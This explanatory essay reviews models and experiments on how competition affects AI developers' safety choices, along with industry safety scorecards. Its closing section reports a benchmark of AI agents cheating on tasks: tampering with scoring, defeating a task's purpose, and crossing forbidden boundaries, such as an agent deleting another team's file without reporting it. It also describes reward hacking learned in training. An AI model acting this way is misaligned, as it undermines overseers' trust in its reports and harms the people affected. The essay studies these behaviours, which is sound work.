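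A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

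When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety depends on its lead Δ, the difference in capability between the top two teams:

*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than Δ / *e*.

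Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.80. If the second team's capability is 0.75, the lead is 0.05 and the leader's safety is 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, its score would drop to 0.50, and the second team could win with a safety just under 0.25. Winning would be worth almost 0.25 to the second team and losing only 0.15, so it would overtake. If the second team's capability is 0.40 instead, the lead is 0.40, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

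In the model, two level teams take no precautions. The second team is always less careful than the leader, because it can threaten to overtake only if it stays close behind. In the two examples its safety is 0.05 and 0.4, half the leader's level or less. This carelessness does no harm there because the second team loses. In the AI industry, the firm in second place still releases its product. Grok produced millions of sexualised images although it had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

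Adding teams increases the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, the chance of disaster is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five.

More information also raises the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If neither of two teams knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster falls from two-thirds to a half. The prediction about who hurries changes if each team knows only its own capability, because a team then can't react to a lead and its safety depends on its own strength. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so the weakest teams cut safety the most. OpenAI had similarly limited information when it released ChatGPT. Public rankings such as Arena have since brought the industry closer to the case in which everyone can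 see the gap.

The model probably exaggerates the pressure on any single launch, because its teams compete in one winner-take-all race, while a company that loses first place in 2026 may regain it in two months. That corresponds to low enmity, at which even a small lead is enough for the leading team to take every precaution. With an enmity of 0.05, the leader in the first example would do so.

### The experiment with paired players

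*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race of this kind. The researchers paired volunteers recruited online, and their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5.

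Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

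The risk from unsafe moves came at the end of the race, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

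The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves, and it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose players chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. Players therefore did respond to the level of risk, but apparently not to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent.

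The opponent's last move mattered much more. For a player who had just played safe in a roughly even race, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The effect was weaker in the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, against a threshold of 0.05).

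The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, which is about falling behind, is considerably weaker. It is an exploratory finding, reached after the main predictions had failed. The two full models differ only in whether they account for a player's first move. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter in one model (*p* = 0.048) and about a fifth in the other (*p* = 0.113). Only the first result passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and only just, so the effect could easily be chance.

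The effect also reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe. If their opponent had played safe, each step they were ahead raised the odds of another unsafe move by roughly a fifth. Since players chose unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, the reversed pattern probably applies to more decisions than the one in the paper's title. In simpler models that average over these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

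The rules of the game make a player's position hard to interpret. Everyone started level and only unsafe moves gained ground, so the player in front had usually been more reckless. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could play unsafe without any risk. A trailing AI company can still suffer a setback, as the investigations of xAI showed.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who used four simple strategies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and two that began with a safe or an unsafe move and then copied the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the risk groups, although none of the strategies considered who was ahead.

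The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's haste than that trailing players hurry. If companies behave the same way, a firm in any position would be more likely to cut its testing after a competitor did. It is far from certain that they do, because the players were competing for a few pounds and their unsafe moves endangered nobody else.

### When two firms can agree to slow down

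In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Knowledge about safety advances at a constant speed *g*, which is a fraction of a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's increases.

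The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge. When both firms race, each firm's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so profits grow by only α − β per unit of capability. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full α per unit.

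In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain an agreement to slow down, because each would gain by breaking it. Above 1, slowing down is stable and all-out racing is not, because each firm would rather slow down whatever its rival did. Between the thresholds, either pattern is stable. Both firms would prefer to slow down, but neither can bring that about alone. If safety knowledge advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain an agreement to slow down at a much lower rate of disaster.

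When the firms do slow down, their behavior depends on their position. The trailing firm races until it catches up. The leader may pause and wait for it, but only if safety knowledge is not too far behind. Otherwise the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Pausing uses up the leader's lead, which resembles Amodei's account of what Anthropic gave up over Mythos.

Firms find restraint harder when progress is hidden. If a firm's new models become visible only after a delay, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With *g* at a half, a four-month delay would allow a lead equal to two months of work at full speed. For some levels of danger, an agreement holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking unreleased models.

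This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information increases the danger. The results differ because teams in their model can use information only to see how close the race is, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an agreement. The fear of being caught keeps both firms slow.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much competition speeds companies up by modelling three identical laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research at all three, the takeoff takes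 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent.

Gan calculated how much a month's delay must improve safety before a laboratory accepts it. He measured safety by accumulated hazard, a running total in which 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total by 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of that. Another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only its own third of a danger that threatens all of them. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

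Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research. The contest's large share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule follows mainly from that choice, so it does not show that real companies mostly race for the prize. The share also depends on the assumed danger, averaging 65 per cent if the risk at full speed is 75 per cent but only 44 per cent if that risk is 25 per cent.

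The effect of extra competitors is more useful for comparing periods of the AI race. With two laboratories competing, each demands a hazard reduction of 0.050 per month. This rises to 0.083 with three laboratories and 0.106 with four. More firms reached the front between 2023 and 2026, so haste should have increased across the industry.

In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories almost stops its research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI,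 so in the model it does not slow the race.

| Work | Leaders | Tied firms | Trailing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities known to all | More careful as the lead grows | Take no precautions when exactly level | Less careful than the leader |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Follow the rival's last move; perhaps a little safer if both have been safe | Follow the rival's last move | Follow the rival's last move; perhaps a little less safe if both have been safe |
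| Fudenberg and Koh | Race if the danger is low; may wait for the rival if it is higher | Race together or slow down together, depending on the danger | Race |
| Gan | No prediction, because the laboratories are identical | Hurry, and more so as their number grows | No prediction |

The predictions differ most for tied firms, which take the greatest risks in the first model but can restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether the leading AI companies can do the same probably depends on how much they see of one another's unreleased work, and they see very little. None of the four studies separates model position from market position, so none covers a case like Google's with Bard. They also deal with the speed of development or general care, whereas a rushed launch may cut only a week of tests on a model that took a year to build.

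### What safety scorecards measure

Scorecards have the advantage of covering real companies. One of the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and also funded Han's work on the experiment. Experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. None did well, and in "existential safety", which concerns the most extreme risks, the best grade was D+ and six companies failed.

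Anthropic came first overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

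Gray Swan, the security company whose public arena OpenAI used to test o3-mini, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a forbidden boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

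| Company | Safety index, July 2026 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The seven models that cheated least in the cheating test came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Both companies also led in model quality, so the scorecards might seem to show that leaders are careful and trailing firms hurry.

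The safety index does not support that conclusion, because its grades mostly reflect a company's policies, publications and organisation over a long period. A company could earn a better mark for information sharing by testing a model for three days and publishing a thorough account than by testing for six months and publishing nothing. Haste should lower a company's grade when it leads to a late or missing system card. But a card can also be missing because the company never intended to write one, as seems to have been true of DeepSeek's R1.

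The cheating rates are an even weaker measure of hurry. Models learn to cheat mainly during reinforcement learning, when a shortcut that gets past the scoring program earns the same reward as honest work. A developer can train a model slowly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Longer testing before launch would reveal the problem, but the company would have to delay the release and retrain the model to remove it. Google's rates also vary too much between models to describe the company as a whole. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

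The rates matter for other reasons. Cawley (2026) relays the concern that a model that cheats on low-stakes tasks would be more dangerous where the stakes are higher. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A company that ignores a high rate to launch on time would be hurrying, but Gray Swan's scores do not include what the company knew before the launch or whether anyone asked for a delay.

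OpenAI did well on two of the measures even though it had hurried the tests of GPT-4o and o3. It came first for risk assessment in the index, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate. That low rate in December 2026 may be partly due to a delay, because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier over similar behaviour.
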